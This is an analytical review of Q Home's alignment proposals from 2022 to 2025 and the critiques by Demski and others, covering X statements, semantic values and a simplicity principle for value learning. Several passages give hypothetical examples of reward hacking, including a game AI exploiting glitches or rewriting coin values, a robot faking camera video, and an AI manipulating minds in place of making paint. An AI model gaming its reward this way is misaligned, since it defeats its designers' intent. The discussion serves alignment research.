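*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes an alternative based on the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms, which give values to events instead of worlds. An event can be anything the agent can think about, such as "my friend visits", and need not settle every detail of the universe. Its value must equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. Say there is a 50% chance that the friend comes by train, which is worth 10 to you, and a 25% chance that they come by car, which is worth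 4. The visit is then worth (0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.75 = 8. In the button case, the agent only needs a probability that it will ever press the button, and this probability goes down with each day of delay.

This answers part of Q Home's August complaint that someone deciding whether to risk their life for a friend has no finished ranking of outcomes to consult. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions". So the two agree more than Demski's objection suggests, though Demski keeps most of expected utility theory. A reviewer of the essay complained that it doesn't explain what language describes the events or how observations change their values, and Q Home's proposal doesn't explain these either.

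### What is it, before what is it good for

Q Home divided the problem into two questions: how an AI would learn to care about the properties of systems, and what people would gain if it did. They had no full answer to the first question, but they thought they knew the answer to the second and that knowing it made the rest easier.

Demski agreed that one can discuss either question without having answered the other, but argued that Q Home was already claiming an enormous gain. The AI in the sweets dialogue seems to preserve everything people care about, beyond just not killing them. It wouldn't keep them dirt-poor to secure the daily supply of sweets, or let in hostile, sweet-loving aliens who counted as human under some warped definition. Demski compared this to hearing that someone knows a quick way to make money. You might ask why you should bother if the amount is $20, but you ask how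 if it is a billion.

He then asked what the proposal *is*, a question he considered more basic than either of these. Q Home had labels for it, "reward economics" and "money system", but no definitions, so any claim about its benefits was vague. At the end of the same comment, Demski noticed that he had mostly kept asking "how" himself. He also liked the billion-dollar comparison less by then, because when a proposal is this fuzzy, nobody can tell whether a given feature leads to it or follows from it.

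Demski mentioned a more concrete line of work on how an AI can reliably refer to anything outside itself. John Wentworth's natural abstraction programme, for example, is about how a system can divide reality into objects. Demski also doubted that simple systems could teach an AI much about norms. He argued that norms arise because many capable agents have to live together, that even one person needs them because it is hard to coordinate with yourself over time, and that a system with agents in it isn't simple. Q Home said they did not understand this point, but believed their own statements would be more specific than statements about norms.

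Q Home planned to split off an easier part of the problem and use it to attack the harder part. Demski called this a dangerous habit because you can spend years on the easy parts of a plan whose hard parts are impossible, and said it is often better to try the hardest part first and fail quickly. Q Home replied that every idea splits a problem up and recombines it, as one does when solving an equation. They added that science still hasn't answered why things move but has broken the question into tiny pieces. Splitting up an equation works because each step keeps the solution the same. Q Home's plan had no such guarantee, and Q Home had only vague ideas about the hard part, getting the AI to care.

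### Five coins and a hundred points

Q Home thought an AI would need three kinds of knowledge about systems:

- **Absolute knowledge:** taking absolute control of a system destroys some property of it.
- **Experience of many systems:** destroying that property is bad in most systems, so it is probably bad in this one.
- **Biases of a specific system:** in this system, "absolute control" means control of about 90% of it.

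They had no idea how an AI would learn the absolute facts or the lessons of experience. They hoped that a method for learning the biases could also teach it these, and illustrated the idea with a video game.

An AI is in a room with 5 coins. Each coin gives reward points and reappears some time after the AI takes it, and the AI needs 100 points. It models the room at two levels, a single coin and multiple coins. It finds a glitch that makes one coin reappear very fast, and is punished for using it. It guesses that it was punished because all its reward came from the single-coin level, so it starts to balance using the glitch with collecting several coins. Then it finds a second glitch, which lets it change what coins are worth. It doesn't make one coin worth 100 points, because that would probably be the same mistake.

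Demski didn't see how anyone could model the room as a single coin. Q Home explained that the AI divides its model of the environment into scales, the smallest of which is taking one coin. Q Home meant the example of the town that values only motion to work the same way. Movement exists at every scale from microbes to people, and learning the town's value means learning how it is distributed across those scales.

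In Demski's own terms, the AI has many hypotheses about what is good, and some of them favour exploiting glitches. Human feedback has counted against some exploits, so the AI learns to avoid anything that looks like a glitch. This is ordinary value learning, but Q Home had claimed to offer something different. Q Home replied that "avoid glitch-like behaviour" is a bad hypothesis for the AI to end up with, because it doesn't translate into human ethics and may "age like milk" as the AI gets smarter and its idea of a glitch changes.

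Q Home is right that two hypotheses can fit the same punishment and lead to different behaviour later. But their preferred hypothesis doesn't do well even in this room. After the punishment, the AI still uses the first glitch part of the time. It could also cheat by using the second glitch to make every coin worth 20 points and then taking each coin once, which gives 5 × 20 = 100 points spread over all the coins. "Avoid glitch-like behaviour" would rule this out. The room is also a case of value learning by the usual definition, because the AI learns from the punishment what its designers want.

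### From "is" to "ought"

Demski suspected that Q Home wanted an AI to learn facts about a system first and then derive rules for action from them, even though facts about how things are don't establish what anyone ought to do. Q Home kept writing that something was "likely to be bad", and Demski couldn't see how an AI would conclude from observation that something is bad without any positive or negative feedback.

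Demski saw two ways this could go wrong. If the AI's description contained only regularities that can never fail, such as the true laws of physics, it would rule out no actions. If it contained anything looser, it might constrain the AI for the wrong reasons. Because the AI is part of the system it studies, it might mistake its own early, clumsy habits for rules and then follow them, and its new behaviour would seem to confirm them.

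Q Home asked for a specific example and suggested one in which an AI destroys some paintings during a task and concludes that paintings are things you can destroy for no reason. They pointed out that human feedback is allowed. Feedback would fix this case if somebody noticed the paintings in time and the AI gave the correction more weight than its own record. But the correction would then come from people, not from the properties of the system.

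Demski had guessed that the AI would infer the proper value of things from its surroundings. For example, if most gold sits in vaults, its value is probably tied to being there. He vaguely remembered earlier work that inferred human values from the built environment, assuming that people are fairly good at arranging the world to suit their preferences. Q Home said their approach was different because it didn't have to start with human values or assume that anyone had optimised anything.

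Demski wrote that learning from the world as it is carries an obvious risk. Because people suffer and die, the AI may decide that suffering and death are good. He thought Q Home's proposal had this problem too, since nearly all its arguments were about leaving things alone and few or none were about improving them. He was willing to ignore this for now because not killing everyone would be such a big win. Q Home's last reply doesn't address the point. Q Home clearly wanted improvements, since the AI in the sweets dialogue made people immortal, but that AI could do so only because it already knew how much a life is worth.

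### X statements

In answer to "what is it?", Q Home introduced the term "X statements". They said the idea was specific enough to believe or reject without a definition, but they listed some properties. According to Q Home, X statements apply outside ethics, and people can easily "charge" them with human values. They are as broad as moral statements but more specific, so one moral statement might correspond to ten X statements, a number Q Home called arbitrary. They are also more closely connected to one another than moral statements are.

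The example is an AI that a person has asked for paperclips. Why shouldn't it turn that person into paperclips?

| Kind of statement | Answer |
|---|---|
| Goal | Not killing the human is part of my goal. |
| Moral | Life, personality, autonomy or consent is valuable. |
| X | Killing the human gives them less than they asked for. |
| X | Destroying the cause of your task is often meaningless. |
| X | In many economies, inanimate objects can't be worth more than lives. |
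| X | This isn't the type of task where killing would be an option. |
| X | Killing humans destroys the value of paperclips, because humans use them. |
| X | It is often best to avoid states of no return. |

Q Home objects that the moral answer requires somebody to define life or consent, and that adding more values only makes things more complicated. The X answers have an advantage here because an AI that found an exception to one would still have the others.

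But they are less broad than Q Home says. Suppose the AI could kill a stranger instead, someone who never asked for paperclips and doesn't use them. The customer would still get everything they asked for, the cause of the task would remain, and paperclips would be worth about as much as before. Of the three remaining answers, the one about economies already ranks lives above objects, and the one about types of task assumes that the AI knows when killing is an option. Both therefore need the moral knowledge that X statements were supposed to make easier to learn. Only the warning about states of no return has no moral content, and it applies equally to cutting down a tree.

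In the same reply, Q Home conceded that people would still have to supply feedback to charge X statements with their values, but expected this to take less work than with other kinds of statement. The gap between "is" and "ought" would also remain, though X statements are "supposed to narrow it down". Some language or process would have to produce the statements, and Q Home had only "some ideas" about how. With these concessions, the proposal is a form of value learning with a particular guess about what the AI should learn first, which is a more modest and more plausible claim than the one Demski had questioned.

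### Values, norms or something else

On 17 September, Q Home published *Should AI learn human values, human norms or something else?*, a four-minute post that Q Home's profile lists with 5 points and one comment. Q Home says it compares ways to learn human ethics and argues that there should be something better than value learning. The "something else" in the title refers to X statements.

A comment on the post led Q Home to a researcher who works on contractualism, roughly the view that morality consists of rules people could agree to live by. Q Home suggested to the researcher that several proposals describe human values as part of something bigger: the size of an AI's effects in impact measures, agreements in contractualism, norms (which also govern language) in Demski's work, and systems in general in Q Home's own account.

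Generalising values to norms could let an AI practise on language and apply the same way of learning to values. By generalising to systems, Q Home hoped the AI could also carry over some of the results, so that a statement about a simple system would become one about human values. The AI would have many overlapping reasons not to turn the world into paperclips, and could reconstruct one value from another.

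Demski thought Q Home's idea sounded good at a high level, but found X statements too vague to say much about. Demski agreed that ethics is a system, but said that to make progress Q Home would have to commit to a concrete hypothesis about which system it is. Contractualism is one such hypothesis. Another is moral naturalism, which reduces moral statements to statements about the natural world. Q Home replied that such a reduction is useful only if the resulting statements have convenient properties, although the account of "good" Q Home had borrowed from Boyd in August is naturalist.

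The post partly answers Demski's question about what the proposal is, since it names a kind of statement that readers can compare with values and norms. It doesn't settle how an AI would learn X statements, or come to care about them, without first learning what people value. Q Home told Demski that the next step was to ask what one could gain by generalising, before guessing at any specific system. Demski had wanted to start with the specific system and ask about the gains afterwards.

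## From 2022 to 2025: experience, three levels of values and a narrower question

The money-system post of September 2022 also has a short passage on ethics and perception that has little to do with trades. Q Home writes that eating a sandwich and loving a sentient being feel fundamentally different, so it is easy to understand, or at least learn, why the being is worth more. They think experience has an internal structure that creates such differences, and that morality grows on this structure as a forest does on hills and valleys. On this view, moral truths are simply truths. Q Home asks whether "my friend isn't a sandwich" is a moral truth.

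They then reverse the idea and say that morality creates experience. Without morality, a person would become "orgasmium", LessWrong's word for something that exists only to feel pleasure. Such a person would use experience only to maximise reward, and would simplify and destroy it in the process.

### From "different" to "more valuable"

As with love and paperclips in August, a difference in kind between two things does not show how to rank them. Hatred also feels completely different from eating a sandwich, but that does not make hatred more valuable. The argument needs some feature of experience that favours love. In a later draft, Q Home suggests that the taste of food is short and intense, while love can be eternal and calm, which helps people not to treat one another as disposable. But a grudge can also be calm and last for decades, and a stranger for whom you feel nothing is no more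 disposable than a friend.

The argument works better as an account of how people come to value each other. In *The importance of studying subjective experience* (October 2022), Q Home says only that the difference in how love feels may give people a strong bias towards valuing it, much as Q Home had said about morality in August. That is plausible, but love could also feel different because people already care about each other, in which case the feeling is not independent evidence that they should. Caring and feeling could also reinforce each other, but that would still not justify the caring.

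### Evolution and experience

Q Home ended the September passage by saying that people miss this structure when they model values as arbitrary utility functions or as products of evolution and past events. But in October they accepted evolution and society as partial explanations of morality, alongside experience. Evolution favours populations that cooperate, and society favours people who do. The October position is better, because evolution may have made love and food feel different. Animals that felt about their young as they felt about food would have left few descendants.

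Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025) gives an evolutionary account that doesn't rely on how things feel. Dearnaley wants a definition of "human values" that an AI could use for value learning. The best-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Dearnaley objects that nobody knows whether this process would settle on a single answer. Evolutionary psychology can explain what people value and why, and can predict when their judgement will fail because their situation is unlike those they evolved in. The proposal describes what people judge to be right and leaves open whether they are correct.

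Dearnaley also argues that moral intuitions don't amount to a utility function, only to an approximate partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. Suppose the intuitions rank outcome A above C but don't place B. Then three complete rankings fit them equally well: B, A, C; A, B, C; and A, C, B. Q Home's person at the edge of the dangerous forest also lacks a complete ranking. Q Home expects this person to find one by examining what the friendship means to them, while Dearnaley would look to the conditions in which human intuitions evolved.

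The two accounts differ most over who counts morally. Q Home notes that in ethics, the ability to have experiences often determines moral worth. Dearnaley argues that people evolved to give moral weight to other evolved beings, so giving it to a constructed AI is a dangerous category error. In Dearnaley's view, a human mind uploaded to a computer would keep its moral weight because evolution shaped its motives. A constructed AI that could suffer would therefore be a hard case for Dearnaley, though anyone who judges moral worth by experience would readily give it moral weight. Dearnaley's theory is better at explaining mistakes. It explains why a craving for sugar is a poor guide to what is good for you, which is hard to tell from the craving itself because it feels much the same whether or not the sugar is good for you.

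### Qualia and value

In the October post, Q Home mainly calls for studying qualia, the felt qualities of experience. They point out that people easily notice the difference between two voices or two personalities, yet have no model of either difference. They argue that such differences create everything meaningful in life, including favourite places, stories and friends. They also think studying qualia may help with AI alignment, because qualia are central to value and meaning. But even if nothing would matter without experience, studying experience might not reveal which things matter more.

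Q Home complains that moral sentimentalism, the view that emotions are the basis of morality, deals with only one experience, the "feeling of wrongness". The definition they quote doesn't support this, since it refers to emotions and desires in general. Q Home admits they haven't read much of the literature.

Q Home also set a very high standard for a theory of qualia. If someone modelled tastes as points in a three-dimensional space, Q Home would ask why there couldn't be tastes in four dimensions, and would want a proof that no other model was possible. One commenter replied that observation is enough to rule out other possible universes. Q Home answered that this may not work for experience, because a theory of experience has to cover every experience anyone could have, observed or not. Another reader suggested that intelligence, desires and qualia might be logically independent. If so,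 even a complete theory of qualia might not help explain what anyone wants.

In *Maybe you can learn exotic experiences via analytical thought* (January 2023), Q Home argues that several features merge into one simple feeling when their combination is important enough. "Long and blue" feels like two properties, but "stretched" feels like one, although it combines an object's length with its normal proportions. Q Home says people can have new experiences by finding interesting properties of things and caring about them. This is close to the reversed version of the sandwich argument, because importance comes first and shapes the experience. Yet Q Home also says in the post that qualia create all meaning and value, and does not explain how both can be true.

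A more useful idea in the post is the "proportion value". Q Home's example is *Fountain*, the urinal that Marcel Duchamp submitted to an exhibition in 1917. Q Home counts it as art as long as at least half of all art is not like it. If fifty of a hundred works are like *Fountain*, all hundred count as art. If another urinal then replaces one of the other fifty, the fifty-one urinals stop counting, and the number of artworks drops from 100 to 49. No fixed value for each object could produce this result, so a thing's value here depends on the system around it.

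For the rule to work, Q Home would have to measure the proportion over a fixed set, such as everything in museums. Otherwise, once the urinals no longer count as art, all the remaining art is unlike *Fountain*, so the urinals qualify again.

The post also introduces "abstract experiences", such as happiness, which may feel different in different people. Q Home uses them to ask whether "aggregate happiness" means anything and what moral status two nearly identical experiences have, but answers neither question. The commenters didn't discuss values. One pointed out that a particular brain can't have every possible experience, and Q Home agreed but said it could still have many strange ones. The same commenter then suggested that skin cells have their own qualia, and Q Home found most of the explanation too technical.

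### Semantic values

In a draft on their LessWrong page for short posts, Q Home tried to fit all of this into one pattern. At the first level, a person explores a single possibility. At the second, they want to explore every possibility and are paralysed by how many there are. At the third, they explore all of them through a single possibility. Q Home applies the pattern to more than a dozen topics, three of which matter most here.

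| Level | Values | Properties | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feeling good: you care only about what is in your mind. | "This person is inherently smart." | The norms of particular communities and the desires of particular people |
| 2 | Real values: you care about things in the world and avoid deluding yourself. | "Anyone is smart under some definition." | General values such as autonomy, whose implications conflict |
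| 3 | Semantic values: you care about the parts of a real system and about its working as it should. | "Everyone is smart, but in a unique way", and the differences matter to the whole. | What different norms and desires have in common in their implications |

Q Home illustrates a semantic value with the example of a friend. You care about the things your friend cares about, but you also want them not to be brainwashed by anyone or controlled by you. You accept that they may one day stop caring about anything, in which case your value dies "a natural death".

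Suppose your friend loves restoring an old boat. If you cared only about feeling good, a pleasant belief that the work was going well would be enough. If you had only a real value, you would want the boat to exist and your friend to love it, and you might secretly manipulate them to keep that love alive. A semantic value rules out such manipulation. It also distinguishes between your friend losing interest in the boat and somebody drugging them, even though they stop caring about the boat in both cases.

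Like the money system, this is compatible with a utility function if the function scores whole histories and not just final states. The idea adds a claim about which histories people care about. It still needs a way to tell a natural death from an unnatural one. Drugs are an easy case, but a persuasive new acquaintance, a long depression or an advertising campaign could also end someone's love of boats. The AI in the sweets dialogue faced the same problem when it had to decide which changes in people's tastes were corruption.

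The draft has a similar sequence for AI. An AI at the first level respects only its own agency and does whatever it wants. At the second, it respects only people's agency, so it has to ask permission even to calculate 2 + 2, and then worries that boring people with questions manipulates them. At the third, it treats its own agency as a continuation of theirs, and starts something they could not reverse only if there is no alternative. Q Home doesn't explain how to build an AI at the third level.

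### The finished version

*Three levels of exploration and intelligence* (16 March 2023) is the finished version of the draft. It keeps the three levels, many of the topics and several examples, but replaces "commitment" with "exploration" and gives a more exact definition. You study a thing, then types of that thing, and then the ways (D) it changes or is changed by something else (Y). Both D and Y must be important outside the original topic.

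The first two levels of values have changed places, so real values now come first and the values inside your mind second. Q Home now defines a semantic value as "a real thing + its meaning + changes" and gives the example of a friendship that you try to preserve while accepting that it may end naturally. Q Home compares such values to games in which you want to win without breaking the rules. The new order fits the general definition no better than the old one. If the first two levels can swap so easily, they are unlikely to be stages in the development of a mind.

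Brainwashing is no longer part of the friend example, but a version of it appears in a new case about a genie that makes coffee. If the genie kills you afterwards, the "game" ends and you can't restart it. If it controls your mind, you can no longer affect the game, and if it makes you addicted to coffee, you can no longer stop playing. Q Home calls these broken symmetries and says they are bad in most tasks. They resemble the X statements. Q Home hoped that studying tasks and games this way would rule out the most obviously awful actions.

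One commenter liked the post but objected to its strongest claim, that every property of intelligence comes down to these levels. They called Y and D "aether variables", which can represent anything after the fact and so can't predict anything. Q Home replied that Y and D are no emptier than the A and B in Bayes' theorem, because "general importance" measures them objectively enough. But Bayes' theorem gives an exact calculation for A and B, and Q Home has none for importance. One of Q Home's own examples supports the commenter. Q Home classifies phlogiston theory, the mistaken idea that burning things release a special substance, as a third-level idea whose Y and D were not abstract enough, a fault that is easy to find now that chemists have a better theory. Q Home acknowledges in the post that they are probably overestimating the third level.

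### A real strawberry

Q Home's 2025 posts address the much narrower question of how to get an AI to care about the real causes of its sensory data. If you ask for a strawberry on a plate, you want a strawberry and not a perfect illusion of one, but both produce the same image. This is the problem of giving an AI "real values", the second level of the 2022 draft.

In a post of 4 February 2025, Q Home imagines an AI that watches a room full of animals through a camera. The AI notes how the animals move and how large they are, then looks for a model of the world that contains objects of similar size and movement. It might settle on the pixels of the camera's screen instead of the animals. Q Home's solution is to prefer the model with the most such objects, since the world contains many moving things that never appear on camera. The AI would also need a limit on the model's complexity, or it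 could invent any number of objects.

A commenter worried about what the AI would do in situations very unlike its training. Q Home replied that the method aimed only to make the AI care about natural causes of its data, and was not directly related to aligning it with human values as a whole.

Q Home (2025) developed the idea on 30 April in *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*. The principle is that, by default, people care only about things they could, in theory, easily understand or influence. The reason given is that anything too hard to understand or influence could not have been part of human values in the past, and new values grow out of old ones. Things are easier to understand if they move continuously, smoothly and slowly and have few parts. So people are most likely to care about a diamond's appearance or the cloud of atoms that forms it, less likely to care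 about single atoms or the photons that bounce off it, and least likely to care about quantum entanglement.

An AI could use this ordering to avoid strange solutions. If its task is to make cars pink, it would be allowed to use paint but not to arrange water droplets in the air to create an illusion, because individual droplets are harder to understand and control. In another example from *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, cameras watch a robot that has to pile up stones. Picking up stones uses simple variables, while faking the video requires complicated ones, so a robot restricted to simple variables would have to actually pile up the stones.

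Q Home compares the principle to a trick for getting infinite lives in a video game. You search the computer's memory for numbers that go down when you lose a life, go up when you gain one and otherwise stay the same. Q Home notes that this often leaves two numbers, the lives you have and the lives shown on the screen, which is the same problem as telling the strawberry from its image. To separate them, the AI needs the further step that Q Home proposes, a series of models that become less simple and predict more.

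The post has 37 points and 34 comments on Q Home's profile. The fifteen posts from August 2022 to March 2023 average 6.6 points. The profile's note about worse posts from before 2024 doesn't specify which ones, so it is not a retraction of the earlier account. In February 2026, the April post was the newest listed on the profile.

### A box around human values

The commenter plex called the principle "actually pretty cool", though they suspected it would greatly limit what an AI could do. Others doubted it was true. TsviBT's counterexample was friendship, in which you care about a mind that you never fully understand and that can always surprise you. Q Home replied that people care only about the comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. For example, you may not know which number a random-number generator will produce next and still want nobody to tamper with it.

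The reply fits the earlier example of the friend. You don't choose your friend's concerns, but you would object if someone rewrote the process that produces them. TsviBT thought this described only how people pursue their values over short periods, and that an AI's values would have to survive truly new ways of thinking.

Davidmanheim gave the example of cooking, which people improved for millennia without understanding its chemistry or their own brains. Q Home answered that understanding a thing means understanding how it normally behaves, so a caveman understands his spear without knowing atomic theory. This deals with the example but weakens the principle, because if knowing how something usually behaves is enough, almost anything people already care about will pass the test.

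Charlie Steiner's objection is more damaging because it applies to the pink cars. Paint seems simple only because an industry already makes it. An AI that started with no technology might find it easier to manipulate people's minds than to recreate the supply chain. Q Home replied that if making paint were that complicated, the AI should either not do it or keep the process from affecting people. To follow this rule, the AI would have to know which effects on people count. The rule has to allow a change in what people see, since the cars are supposed to look pink.

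Q Home told Davidmanheim that the proposal "doesn't tackle advanced value learning". They wanted to draw a box around human values and tell the AI not to disturb the contents, even if it didn't know exactly what those values were. TristanTrim asked about people who improve their own minds and come to care about ever more complicated things. Q Home said that the principle only has to hold for current values, because the aim is a safe AI that carries out particular tasks.
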